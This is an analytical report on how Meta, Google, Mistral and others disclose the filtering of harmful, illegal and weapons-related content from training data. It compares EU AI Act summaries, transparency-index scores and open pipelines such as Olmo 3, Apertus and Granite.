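Enkrypt AI's 2025 tests, which also covered child safety, provide some outside evidence on refusals by Mistral's models. Enkrypt AI reported that the two Pixtral models were 18 to 40 times more likely than the comparison models to produce dangerous CBRN information in response to adversarial prompts. As with the child safety result, Enkrypt AI reported the ratio without failure rates, and differences in refusal training could explain it even if the pretraining data did not differ.

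### Developers that claim a weapons filter

OpenAI states in one sentence of the model card for gpt-oss, an open-weight model released in August 2025, that it filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. It says it reused the CBRN filters it had built for GPT-4o, an earlier closed model.

OpenAI's description is far more informative than "filtering the data the model learns from" because it specifies the stage of training, the subject and the origin of the filter. OpenAI does not disclose how much text it removed or how much of the hazardous text the filter caught. It did provide some separate evidence about the risk by fine-tuning the larger gpt-oss model to be as capable as possible in biology, as a malicious user might. It concluded that even this version stayed below its threshold for "High" capability.

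Anthropic describes a similar filter on its Alignment Science Blog. It used a classifier to find and remove potentially harmful information, mainly about CBRN weapons, from pretraining data. Anthropic says it filtered at this stage because dangerous knowledge is hard to remove later. Methods for making a trained model forget something often leave some of it behind or damage the model's other abilities.

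Anthropic keeps its models' weights private. The argument applies with more force to open-weight models, which developers can't recall.

OpenAI and Anthropic say what kind of material they removed but don't list the documents, so their disclosures wouldn't help an attacker much. Meta, Google and Mistral could disclose the same level of detail.

### The safety chapter of the EU Code of Practice

EU law gives developers of the most capable models a further reason to consider filtering. Providers can use the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Releasing the weights doesn't exempt such a model. CBRN is one of four risks that providers following the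 chapter must always assess, along with cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

The chapter requires safeguards that are appropriate to the risk and robust enough to withstand attacks such as jailbreaks and malicious fine-tuning. Its examples of possible safeguards begin with filtering and cleaning the training data, and include refusal training and monitoring a model's inputs and outputs. For filtering, it mentions text that could give a model bad tendencies, such as misleading accounts of its own reasoning, but not text about weapons. A provider can therefore follow the chapter without a CBRN filter if its other safeguards are good enough.

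That is harder for an open-weight model, because monitoring and refusals don't reliably work after its release. If the model has dangerous biological abilities, its provider would have few options left on the list, one of which is data filtering. If it doesn't, the provider can rely on tests that show this.

Google and Mistral signed the Code. Signatories have to describe their safeguards to the European Commission's AI Office in a report on each model with systemic risk. They have to publish only a summary of the report, and only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. Google or Mistral could therefore have told the AI Office about a CBRN filter without telling the public.

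Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code, which it said created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Meta still has to comply with the Act and show in some other way that its safeguards are adequate.

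## What the EU's required summaries say about removed content

Meta could refuse to sign the Code of Practice, but the AI Act requires it, like Google and Mistral, to publish a summary of its training content. All three have done so. The form includes a field on the removal of illegal content, so readers can compare the companies' answers.

### What Article 53(1)(d) requires

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires "a sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training" a model. An explanatory paragraph in the Act says the summary should be "generally comprehensive" rather than "technically detailed", partly to protect trade secrets. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides a form for the summary with three parts: general information, data sources and data processing. The form covers all stages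 of training, so a filter mentioned there isn't necessarily a pretraining filter.

A provider must publish the summary by the day it puts the model on the EU market. Providers of older models have until August 2027 and may omit information they can't recover despite their best efforts, but they must explain why. Meta or Mistral might use this exception for models from 2023 if they no longer have full records of how they filtered the data.

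The large companies were slow to publish summaries for their newer models. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports a January 2026 search that found no summaries from Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Google put Gemma 4 on the EU market in April 2026 and dated the first version of its summary 31 July, two days before the AI Office could start imposing fines. Mistral's summary for Ministral 3 8B is dated 31 July 2025, four months before the model's release, but the year is probably a typo for 2026.

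### Why the field leaves out most weapons-related text

Providers use field 3.2, "Removal of illegal content", to describe in general terms how they kept material illegal under EU law out of the training data, or removed it. The European Commission gives blacklists, keywords and classifiers as examples. It doesn't ask for figures, and it lets providers withhold details of their internal practices.

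The Commission calls these measures "advisable" if the data is likely to include illegal material. The template therefore requires providers to describe any filtering but doesn't require them to filter. A provider that had removed nothing could fill in the field correctly by saying so, although it might then face liability under other laws, such as those on CSAM.

Among illegal content, the Commission specifically names CSAM, terrorist content and the unauthorised use of protected works. EU law on terrorist content online covers instructions for making weapons to commit an attack, but exempts material published for education or research. If a dataset contained a terrorist group's guide to making a nerve agent and a journal article on the chemistry of related pesticides, the field would cover only the guide, even if a trained chemist could learn more from the article.

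This limit fits the summary's purpose, which is mainly to help people enforce their legal rights. A lawful virology paper doesn't infringe anyone's rights just because it is dangerous. But a company could give a complete answer in field 3.2 without disclosing whether it removed every paper on dangerous viruses or none of them. The same applies to most adult pornography and to insults that are legal.

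A company could disclose a filter for weapons-related material in field 3.3, which is for any other information about data processing. Google left this field blank for Gemma 4, while Mistral marked it as not applicable for Ministral 3 8B, as did Meta for Muse Spark. This is very weak evidence that the companies had no such filter, because the field is optional and signatories of the Code can describe a filter confidentially to the AI Office.

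### Google's "may involve"

Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers the whole Gemma 4 family. In field 3.2, Google writes that its data processing "included techniques such as safety filtering". It adds that this process "may involve filtering irrelevant or harmful content", including content that is "pornographic, violent, or violative of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) laws".

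In the first statement, Google clearly says it did some kind of safety filtering for Gemma 4. The second explains what that filtering could have involved but doesn't commit Google to having removed any particular kind of content, so readers still can't tell what was removed.

Google has made firmer statements in documents that the law did not require. In the Gemma 2 model card, it wrote that it had applied "rigorous" CSAM filtering, and in its child safety paper, it said it uses hash matching and classifiers on its training datasets. Google probably kept these precautions for Gemma 4, which was trained on images, audio and video as well as text.

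The word "may" has at least two more likely explanations. Google might have written one description to cover models with different training data. The AI Accountability Lab's *Gemma 4* (2026), a review by researchers who grade these summaries, notes that the text is almost the same as Google's summary for Gemini 3 Pro, a closed model. Google's lawyers might also have preferred cautious wording because an inaccurate summary can lead to a fine. Both explanations are compatible with Google having run every filter it mentions, but the sentence would also be true if Google had run none of them on Gemma 4's data.

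Google also used nearly the same sentence in field 3.1, where providers explain how they respect copyright holders' requests to keep their work out of training data. Filtering out violent content is unrelated to such requests, which makes it more likely that Google reused standard text.

### Mistral's two stages

Mistral AI's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) for Ministral 3 8B gives the most detail of the three about removed content. Mistral describes one set of measures it applies when acquiring data and another it applies when processing it.

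Mistral writes that at the first stage it sources public datasets that are "subject to industry-recognized mechanisms" for excluding illegal and harmful content. Its examples are blacklisting, automated classification and robots.txt. Mistral does not specify here who did the filtering. The people who compiled the datasets may have done it, and Mistral may only have chosen datasets it believed were already filtered.

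It is strange to include robots.txt. A website's owner uses this file to tell crawlers, the programs that copy web pages, which pages to leave alone. It is useful for respecting the owner's wishes but has little to do with whether the content is legal, since the owner of a site that sells stolen card numbers can allow crawlers to copy every page.

The first stage also covers only publicly available datasets. Elsewhere in the summary, Mistral reports using its own crawlers, private datasets from other companies and data from users of its products. Any filtering of those sources would have to happen in the second stage or through measures that Mistral doesn't describe in this field.

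At the second stage, Mistral applies "proprietary filters, deduplication, and safety classifiers" to find and remove "any residual illegal content". Mistral clearly states that it does this filtering itself. The summary adds to the company's paper on Ministral 3, which doesn't explain how Mistral filters harmful text, and ties the general description Mistral gave Thorn to a named open-weight model. The summary doesn't necessarily cover the training data of Mistral Small 3.1, the older model from which Mistral made Ministral 3.

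Mistral gives no figures for either stage, though "residual" suggests that the first had already removed most of the illegal content. Suppose the original data had 10,000 illegal pages. If the first stage caught 90% of them and the second caught half of the rest, 500 would remain. If the first caught 20% and the second caught 5% of the rest, 7,600 would remain. Mistral could use the same description in both cases. The word "any" doesn't show that all the illegal content was removed, because a filter can only remove what it recognises.

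Mistral refers to "illegal and harmful content" at the first stage but only to illegal content at the second, so it doesn't explicitly claim that its own classifiers remove harmful but lawful text. They may well do so, since classifiers score text for threats or abuse and can't easily tell whether a court would consider it illegal.

### Meta's "proactive measures"

Meta lists its summaries among its *Regulatory and Other Transparency Reports*. Its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) covers Muse Spark, which was a closed model when Meta wrote the summary. The answer in field 3.2 is two sentences long.

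Meta first writes that the training data went through "several curation methodologies such as cleaning, filtering, summarization and ratings", but it doesn't connect any of these with illegal content. Summarising and rating documents are common ways to improve the quality of training data, and the Commission tells providers not to count that kind of data selection as a measure against illegal content.

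The second sentence, about illegal content, is even vaguer. Meta "takes proactive measures aimed at preventing the inclusion of illegal content" in its datasets for generative AI. "Proactive" only means that Meta acts before a problem arises. Scanning every image with PhotoDNA would count, but so would a contract clause forbidding data suppliers to send illegal files. "Aimed at" describes only what Meta intends. The sentence also covers Meta's generative AI datasets in general, so it doesn't show which measures Meta used for Muse Spark.

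Meta has been much more specific elsewhere. The Llama 3 paper names Meta's method for finding CSAM in training images, and Meta told Thorn which sources it exempts from filtering. The summary refers readers to Meta's transparency page for more about its training data, but that page is no more specific than the summary.

Muse Glimmer has a separate summary, so Meta's answer for Muse Spark doesn't necessarily apply to it.

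The table compares the three answers in field 3.2.

| | Gemma 4 | Ministral 3 8B | Muse Spark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm claim | Google did "safety filtering" | Mistral applies its own filters and classifiers to remove illegal content | Meta takes "proactive measures" against illegal content |
| Illegal content named | CSAM, after "may involve" | No specific kind | No specific kind |
| Lawful content named | Pornographic and violent content, after "may involve" | "Harmful" content, at the first stage only | None |
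| Methods | "Safety filtering" | Blacklisting, classifiers, proprietary filters, deduplication | "Filtering", not linked to illegal content |
| Weapons-related material | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Amount removed | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

None of the answers mentions personal information either. Google and Mistral both say elsewhere that they filter some of it out, so an omission here doesn't show that a company had no filter.

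### The AI Accountability Lab's grades

The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, searches for these summaries and grades them. Blankvoort and colleagues, two of whom work there, developed the grading method. They wrote 242 questions about the form and weighted each from 1 to 25 by importance. A summary earns full, half or no marks on each question, and questions that don't apply to a model don't count. One researcher scores each summary and another checks the result.

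The scores produce two grades, one for transparency and one for usefulness. The transparency grade reflects whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. The usefulness grade reflects whether people can find the information, understand it and act on it, for example to find out whether a company used their work.

The number of summaries has grown quickly. In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues found four, plus a similar document from Microsoft. By 7 August, the AI Accountability Lab had found 39, according to its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). The Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* now lists 80, of which the Lab has graded 64.

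The Lab also lists 46 models that it believes need a summary but for which it found none, including Mistral's Devstral 2, Google's DiffusionGemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss. OpenAI's voluntary model card for gpt-oss is nevertheless much clearer about filtering weapons-related material than any of the three answers in field 3.2. Muse Spark Open and Mistral Large 4, both released in October, are on neither list.

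The Lab calls its list of missing summaries preliminary, and some of the summaries on it may exist. Providers are supposed to publish their summaries in a clearly visible place, but the Lab wrote in August that it had found those from Google, Anthropic and Mistral only by chance. Mistral offers its documentation for Mistral Large 3 as a zip file.

The table below gives scores out of 100 from the AI Accountability Lab's *Overview of Quality Assessment Findings*. The last two columns cover only the data processing part of the form, which includes field 3.2.

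| Model | Grades (transparency / usefulness) | Overall transparency | Overall usefulness | Data processing, transparency | Data processing, usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad (Pleias) | A+ / A+ | 97 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Pleias 1.0 (Pleias) | A / A+ | 94 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | A / A+ | 90 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 | C+ / C | 61 | 53 | 90 | 67 |
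| Ministral 3, all three sizes | C / C | 58 | 58 | 100 | 78 |
| Mistral Large 3 and Mistral Small 4 | C / C | 54 | 58 | 100 | 78 |
| Muse Glimmer | C / D+ | 53 | 49 | 66 | 48 |
| Muse Spark | C / D+ | 53 | 48 | 66 | 48 |

The Lab describes a C as "marginal" and a D+ as "inadequate". The best grades went to small developers that are unusually open about their data. They also had less to explain. None of the top three summaries needed details about user data, for example, while Google, Mistral and Meta all trained on data from their users.

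Small differences between grades don't mean much. For example, Gemma 4 has gone from a C to a C+ since August, though its transparency score rose only from 59.54% to 61%.

### How much of a grade depends on filtering

Only four of the 242 questions are about field 3.2. They cover whether the provider describes any measures and whether the description is easy to understand, accurate and relevant. The AI Accountability Lab's *Methodology* gives each question 15 points, for a total of 60 out of about 1,890 when every question applies to a summary, or about 3%. The questions about the list of websites the provider crawled are worth 100 points.

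Most of the points the three companies lost were for disclosing too little about their data sources. Google was required to name the large public datasets it used, but wrote only that they came from "educational, government, legal, and research sectors". This is a serious gap for writers who want to know whether Google used their books, but it has little to do with safety filtering.

The published scores indicate roughly how the Lab marked field 3.2 itself. Gemma 4 scored 58.33% for completeness in the data processing part. With optional fields left out, this score depends on whether Google answered the question about signing the Code (3 points) and whether it described any measures against illegal content (15 points). Since 58.33% of 18 is 10.5, Google must have received 3 points for the first and 7.5, or half marks, for the second.

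The same calculation gives Meta half marks for describing measures in the Muse Spark summary. The AI Accountability Lab's *Muse Spark* (2026) also gives it 50% for relevance, perhaps because Meta mentioned summaries and ratings. Judging by the scores in the lab's *Ministral 3 3B* (2026), Mistral got full marks on all four questions. Its summary for that model is largely identical to the one for the 8B model. The totals for field 3.2, out of 60 points, are therefore 60 for Ministral 3, 52.5 for Gemma 4 and 45 for Muse Spark.

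This ranking reflects how much each company committed itself to, not whose filter works best. The Lab assumes that a statement is correct unless something in the summary contradicts it, so it gave all three answers full marks for accuracy. A company that invented a filter would also get full marks if nothing in its summary contradicted the claim.

Muse Glimmer has the same data processing scores as Muse Spark. Mistral Large 3 and Mistral Small 4 have the same scores as Ministral 3. Each company probably gave similar answers for these models, though different answers can earn the same score.

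In August the Lab criticised the word "may" in a Microsoft summary with similar wording to Google's, because people whose rights are at stake can't tell whether Microsoft took the action for a given model. It called such wording "dangerously incomplete and misleading" from a legal standpoint. The Lab also pointed out that the field on illegal content in xAI's summary for its Grok model didn't mention CSAM or any relevant measures.

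### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office can check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, demand corrections and impose fines. It won't check whether a model was trained on particular content. It could therefore object that Google's phrase "may involve" doesn't describe what the company did, but reviewing a summary wouldn't show how much illegal content Google's filters missed.

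Blankvoort and colleagues report that, before enforcement began, Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv they were working to understand the requirements. Mistral did not respond. All three companies have since published summaries, although the Lab still considers some missing.

The AI Office is investigating compliance with the duty to publish summaries, according to the AI Accountability Lab, which cites Euractiv. The Lab doesn't name the companies involved or report any fines. The Lab has been sharing its findings with the AI Office, but its grades have no legal force, and a C doesn't mean a company has broken the law.

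Some critics think the template asks for too little. The think tank Open Future, which had proposed its own version, objects in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* that the Commission accepts broad ranges where it should require precise figures on the size, composition and origin of datasets. Field 3.2 has a similar weakness, since a provider can answer it in full without giving any numbers.

The Commission can revise the template. It could ask providers to state, for each kind of illegal content, whether they filtered the training data of the model in question, and at which stage. A yes or no would reveal no trade secrets, and it would prevent providers from answering with "may".

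## Which filtering statements an outsider could check

An outsider can check a statement only if it is specific enough to be wrong and there is some way to find out whether it is. Google's sentence about what its filtering "may involve" fails the first condition, because it would be true whatever Google removed. Whether a statement can be checked is separate from how good the filter is, since a company could describe an excellent filter vaguely or a poor one in detail.

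### What a testable statement contains

Suppose a developer says it scored every English and French web page in a model's pretraining data with a threat classifier that anyone can download, then removed the pages that scored above 0.8. This removed 0.4% of the pages. It also reports that, on a test set of 5,000 pages labelled by people, the classifier caught 82% of the threatening pages and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the others. A university team has a copy of the data.

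The developer's claim covers only threats, so finding pornography in the data wouldn't contradict it. The method is hard to interpret without the threshold, because the same classifier would remove far fewer pages at 0.99 than at 0.8. The claim is also limited to English and French web pages in pretraining, so it doesn't rule out threats in German pages or in the post-training examples.

The amount removed is most useful together with the error rates. If a share p of the original pages is threatening, the classifier removes 0.82p correctly and 0.001(1 − p) by mistake, and these have to add up to 0.4%:

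0.82p + 0.001(1 − p) = 0.004

This gives a p of about 0.37%. For every 100 million pages, the developer removed about 300,000 threatening ones and 100,000 harmless ones, and left about 66,000 threatening ones in the data. A reader given only the 0.4% figure could infer almost nothing about how many threatening pages were left.

Readers have to take the developer's word for all of this until someone independent can examine the data. The university team could then take a random sample of the remaining pages and count the threats. Access to the data is therefore the most valuable item, because it lets outsiders measure some of what the developer did not disclose.

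### One sentence from each company

The table applies these tests to one of the more informative sentences from each company. Meta's comes from the Llama 3 paper and describes its website filters. Google's comes from the Gemma 3 report and covers personal information. Mistral's comes from its EU summary for Ministral 3 8B and describes the second stage of filtering.

| | Meta, Llama 3 | Google, Gemma 3 | Mistral, Ministral 3 8B |
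|---|---|---|---|
| Category removed | Partly: adult sites, sites with much personal information, and "unsafe" or harmful sites under unnamed standards | Partly: "certain" personal information and other sensitive data | Broadly: illegal content, with no kinds named |
| Method | Partly: filters on websites and domains | Missing | Partly: unnamed filters and classifiers, and deduplication |
| Threshold | Missing | Missing | Missing |
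| Data and stage covered | Web data for pretraining | Pretraining data | Unclear, because the EU form covers all stages |
| Amount removed | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Error rates | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Independent access | Missing | Missing | Missing |

Meta's claim to filter known adult domains out of Llama 3's training data would be the easiest to disprove. It would look false if someone with access to the data found thousands of pages from one of the best-known pornographic sites, but Meta hasn't published the data. Google's claim to remove "certain" information would be hard to disprove even with access to Google's data. A researcher who found someone's home address there couldn't show that home addresses were among the information Google meant to remove.

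### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at several US universities have been scoring AI companies' disclosures since 2023. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) asked 100 yes-or-no questions about what each of 13 companies had disclosed about its main model. The average score was about 41, down from 58 a year earlier. The comparison is rough because 55 of the questions were new, but Meta's score halved and Mistral's fell by more than two-thirds.

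Three questions cover whether the company discloses all its data processing methods, the purpose of each, and how it carries each one out. Two more cover whether a financially independent organisation has direct access to the data and whether the company describes the data well enough for others to reproduce it. The table shows the results for the three companies and for IBM, which had the highest total score.

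| Question | Meta, Llama 4 | Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mistral, Medium 3 | IBM, Granite 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processing methods | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Purpose of each method | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Techniques used | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Independent access to the data | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Data replicable by others | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Of the three companies' models that the index covers, only Llama 4 is open-weight. The other two, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mistral Medium 3, don't have public weights. The index has no score for Gemma or for any model whose weights Mistral has released, and it predates the companies' EU summaries. Developers that publish weights aren't always open about other matters. Among open-weight developers, Wan and colleagues found that IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 points, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30.

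In an undated Hugging Face discussion, *Need info on pre-training and instruction-tuning data*, a member of Google's Gemma team wrote that the company had not released specifics of Gemma's pretraining or fine-tuning and was exploring ways to share more.

Google earned its one point in the table by telling the index team that it filters for quality, performance and compliance with its policies, and removes "certain personal information". The wording is almost the same as in the Gemma reports. According to the *Google Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, the scorers gave no point for methods because they couldn't tell whether Google had listed them all.

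In one answer, Google wrote that it applies safety filtering to Gemini's pretraining data for its "strictest policies". It then listed six policies, one of which covers instructions for activities that could cause real-world harm, but didn't specify which are the strictest. If the policy on harmful instructions is among them, Google may remove some weapons instructions before training. The answer was about Gemini rather than Gemma.

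Mistral did not send the index team a report, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), so the team compiled one from public documents. Mistral got none of the 34 points for the data, computing power and other resources behind its model. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* quotes a help page on which Mistral says, "We do not communicate on our training datasets." On the same page, Mistral says it also keeps the datasets for its open-source models proprietary, so the policy is relevant here even though the scored model, Medium 3, is closed. EU law has since required Mistral to write about its datasets, however briefly, so the policy is now less absolute.

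None of the index's data questions cover the threshold for removing harmful content, the amount a filter removed or its error rates, which are all needed to test a filter. A company could therefore earn all five points in the table without disclosing how well any safety filter works.

### Whether Meta's zeros are fair

Meta's zeros look harsh given that the Llama 3 paper describes filtering in detail. The paper would almost certainly have earned the point for purposes under the index's rules, since Google earned it with vaguer wording, and it might also have earned the points for methods and techniques.

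Wan and colleagues scored Llama 4, and Meta never stated that it had reused the Llama 3 filters for that model. Although Meta took part in the index, Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* lists "Not disclosed" for all three questions about processing. Meta could also have challenged the scores, because Wan and colleagues sent every company its draft results. On average, companies clarified or corrected about 19 of their 100 answers.

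Meta arguably deserved a point on purposes, because it had written in its Llama 4 announcement that it filtered data to make the models safer. The other zeros seem fair. They show that Meta disclosed much less about this model than about the previous one, not that it stopped filtering. Of the six companies in all three editions of the index, Meta ranked first in 2023 and last in 2025.

### Data inherited from other models

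Even a precise claim about a model's own training data can fail to cover part of what the model learned. Muse Glimmer, Ministral 3 and Gemma 4 all learned from older or larger models, each in a somewhat different way.

Gemma 4's training data included synthetic data, meaning text written by another model, Gemini 3. Suppose Google removed every page about making a particular toxin from Gemma 4's web data, but Gemini 3 had learned from those pages. If Gemini 3 then wrote chemistry lessons for Gemma 4, they could contain some of what the filter had removed. Google could prevent this by filtering the lessons too, but an outsider can't tell whether it did from its one-sentence description of Gemma 4's pretraining filters.

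Distillation, which Meta used for Muse Glimmer, can be harder to filter. In one common form, a smaller model (the student) learns the probabilities that a larger one (the teacher) gives to every possible next word. If the teacher has memorised a youth coach's phone number, it will give the right digits a high probability after the words "call the coach on". The student can learn the number from those probabilities even if a filter has removed it from the student's training text.

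Ministral 3 started as a cut-down copy of Mistral Small 3.1, so filtering the text for its later training can't remove the knowledge already in its weights. The model may still lose some of that knowledge during that training.

It is unclear how much harmful knowledge these three models learned from their teacher models. A small model can't retain all of a large model's knowledge, and a student trained only on arithmetic problems will probably learn little virology from its teacher. But a company that wants to claim a model never learned something also has to account for the teacher's training data.

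The companies' disclosures about the teacher models don't help an outsider much. Google (2026) published a separate EU summary for Gemini, in which it gives January 2025 as the knowledge cut-off for Gemini 3 Pro, but its wording on filtering is nearly the same as for Gemma 4. Meta's summary for Muse Spark is no more specific, and Mistral has until August 2027 to publish one for Mistral Small 3.1.

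Companies earn a point in the transparency index for naming the models from which they derived their own, and seven of the 13 did. Llama 4 earned three of the four points in that part of the index, and only IBM and Writer earned the fourth, so Meta must have been one of the seven. Google and Mistral earned none of the four for Gemini 2.5 and Medium 3. Naming the original models is useful, but a company can earn the point without disclosing how it filtered those models' data.

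### Olmo 3, a pipeline that outsiders can rerun

The Allen Institute for AI, a US nonprofit, publishes the training data for its Olmo models along with the weights. The release described in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) also includes the code that processed the data and the classifiers that sorted it.

Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They used a blocklist to remove spam and adult sites, then dropped pages that were too short, too long, repetitive, full of symbols or not in English. This left 38.8 billion documents. Removing exact copies cut the number to 12.8 billion, and removing near-copies cut it to 9.8 billion. They then deleted long passages that appeared more than once, leaving 9.7 billion documents.

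The first stage removed 84.6% of the documents, but most of these were probably junk or in other languages, so the figure doesn't show how much pornography the blocklist caught. An outsider can find out, because the archive and the code are public. The team also sorted the remaining pages into 24 topics, including "Adult Content". A researcher could read a sample from that topic to see what the blocklist missed.

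Ettinger and colleagues' most detailed safety filter was for personal information in a separate collection of PDF files, mostly from academic sites. They based its rules on the type of document because a conference paper and a bank statement can both contain a name and an employer, but only the paper is meant for the public. They used Google's Gemma 3 12B to check the first page of each file for sensitive details, such as government ID numbers or medical information about a named person, and the smaller Gemma 3 4B to classify the document from its first 5,000 characters. They then removed files that contained such details and weren't of a type meant for publication. This removed 4.9% of the PDFs, reducing the collection from 156 million to 148 million.

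This description is detailed enough for a reader to spot a weakness. If a 60-page file has a harmless first page and a list of patients on page 40, the filter will probably keep it. Anyone can search the published PDFs for cases like this. Finding harmless files that the filter removed would be harder, because the published collection has already been filtered.

Open training data isn't necessarily strictly filtered. Ettinger and colleagues mention no toxicity classifier in their main account of Olmo 3's web data, and they don't describe a filter for weapons-related text in either the web pages or the PDFs. When Meta, Google or Mistral leaves out such details, readers can only guess whether a filter was used, but a biosecurity researcher could run a word list like O'Brien and colleagues' over Olmo 3's data and count the virology papers.

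Rerunning the whole pipeline would take a lot of computing power, but Ettinger and colleagues also published a sample of about 150 billion tokens for experiments that need less. Other developers reuse the data. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026) describes combining Olmo 3's web pages with several other public datasets and removing duplicates, which made up 11.6% of the tokens. Most duplicates were overlaps between datasets drawn from Common Crawl, so the figure isn't evidence of a fault in Olmo 3's deduplication.

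In a later training stage, Olmo 3 also learned from reasoning examples generated by Alibaba's QwQ model. These made up 1.87 billion of the roughly 100 billion tokens in that stage. Alibaba hasn't published QwQ's training data, but the examples are public, so outsiders can read all of them.

### Apertus and its 5% rule

The training data for Apertus, a model from Swiss universities and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, was filtered for toxicity using a published threshold. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (*Apertus*, 2025) trained a classifier for each of nine languages on examples that annotators had scored for racial, sexual, religious and disability bias, and for violence and abuse. They released the classifiers and the code for rebuilding the training data.

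The Apertus filter removes the 5% of documents with the highest toxicity scores in each language. This makes the amount removed clear, but the amount is the same whether a language has a lot of toxic text or hardly any. If 1% of a language's documents were toxic, at least four out of five removals would be mistakes, and if 8% were toxic, at least three out of eight toxic documents would remain. Meta's classifier flagged only about 0.2% of Llama 2's English documents. If 0.2% of Apertus's English documents were toxic, at least 96% of those removed would be harmless, though the two teams defined toxicity differently.

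Hernández-Cano and colleagues describe the filter without giving its error rates. The classifiers are public, so another team could measure those rates by labelling a few thousand documents.

The paper's abstract describes the training data as filtered for toxic content but leaves out large gaps in the filter. Apertus was trained on text in 1,811 languages, and the toxicity classifiers cover nine. The team also didn't run them on code, mathematics or two English collections that other developers had already selected for educational value. One of these, FineWeb-Edu, supplied the English web text for the first 5 trillion of the larger model's 15 trillion training tokens. Selecting for educational value probably removes most abuse, but it would tend to keep a well-written lecture on dangerous viruses.

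The filter for personal information is just as easy to assess. It replaces email addresses, IP addresses and international bank account numbers with markers. It doesn't replace phone numbers, so they would stay in the data.

### IBM Granite's middle course

IBM discloses a lot about the data for its open-weight Granite models but doesn't publish the full dataset. The company describes an eight-step pipeline in Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*. One step removes sites blocklisted for sharing pirated or harmful content. Another uses classifiers to remove hate, abuse and profanity (HAP).

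IBM does the HAP filtering with Data Prep Kit, its own open-source software. It also names its main data sources and has published the recipe for GneissWeb, a 10-trillion-token dataset it used for Granite. IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI* adds that the company donated the software and the recipe to the Linux Foundation, and that Common Crawl has released GneissWeb's annotations. An outsider could therefore rebuild much of the web data.

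In its answers for the index, however, IBM does not give the HAP filter's threshold, the amount removed or the error rates. It is more exact about quality filtering, reporting that it removes documents in which more than 90% of the lines are bullet points.

IBM gave an independent auditor, Schellman, access to the data for certification under ISO 42001. That standard covers how an organisation manages its AI work, so a certificate doesn't show how much abuse the filter missed. But the audit shows that a company can let outsiders inspect its data without publishing it.

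Granite was also trained partly on other models' output. IBM discloses that it generated some post-training examples with two of Mistral's Mixtral models. Mistral's paper on the first of these describes the pretraining data only as multilingual, so even IBM, which has the best score in the index, can't fully explain where Granite's knowledge came from.

The table compares one filter from each developer. "Not stated" means that the information does not appear in the two papers' accounts of the filters or in IBM's answers for the index.

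| | Olmo 3 | Apertus | Granite 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category removed | PDFs with sensitive personal details that aren't meant for the public | Toxic text, defined by the annotators' scores | Hate, abuse and profanity |
| Method | Gemma 3 models and rules for each document type | Public classifiers | Classifiers run with open-source software |
| Threshold | Rules, not a score | Top 5% of scores in each language | Not stated |
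| Data covered | PDFs for pretraining | Web text in nine languages, with exceptions | Not stated separately for this filter |
| Amount removed | 4.9% of PDFs | 5% of documents in each filtered collection | Not stated |
| Error rates | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Independent access | Anyone can download the data | Anyone can rebuild the data with the code | An auditor has access, and many sources are public |

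None of the three gives error rates. This doesn't matter as much for Olmo 3 and Apertus, because outsiders can estimate them.

### Reasons for secrecy

Google told the index team that detailed reporting about training data could help attackers with attacks on privacy and with data poisoning, which means planting text online so that a future model will learn from it. This concern has some merit, because if a company published its toxicity classifier and threshold, a propagandist could rewrite a page until it passed.

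The risk is mainly to future models, though. Apertus used web pages collected up to 2024, and its developers released the classifiers in 2025, when it was too late to slip anything into that data. The argument is also weaker for weapons-related material, because the virologists who write the papers aren't trying to get past a filter. An attacker would also gain little from knowing that a filter removed 0.4% of pages and caught 82% of threats. Google has good reasons for withholding its classifiers and lists of sources, but much weaker ones for withholding the categories, amounts and error rates.

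Privacy is a better argument against publishing the data itself. If Olmo 3's filter missed a bank statement, anyone can now download it. Giving an auditor access instead, as IBM did, avoids this problem.

Wan and colleagues point out that copyright lawsuits also discourage companies from disclosing their training data, and note that Anthropic settled one for $1.5 billion. A list of sources can become evidence in court. The Apertus team reduced this risk by removing pages from sites that had opted out of AI crawling by January 2025, even when the pages were older than the opt-out. This removed about 8% of their English tokens and 4% of their other tokens. A company that has not removed such pages takes a bigger legal risk if it publishes the same details.

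But copyright can't explain why a company won't reveal what share of hate speech its filter catches, since it could publish that figure without naming any source. For CSAM, there is a strong reason to share such figures only with regulators or trusted experts, because a company that reported catching 90% of it would be admitting that it had probably trained on the other 10%.

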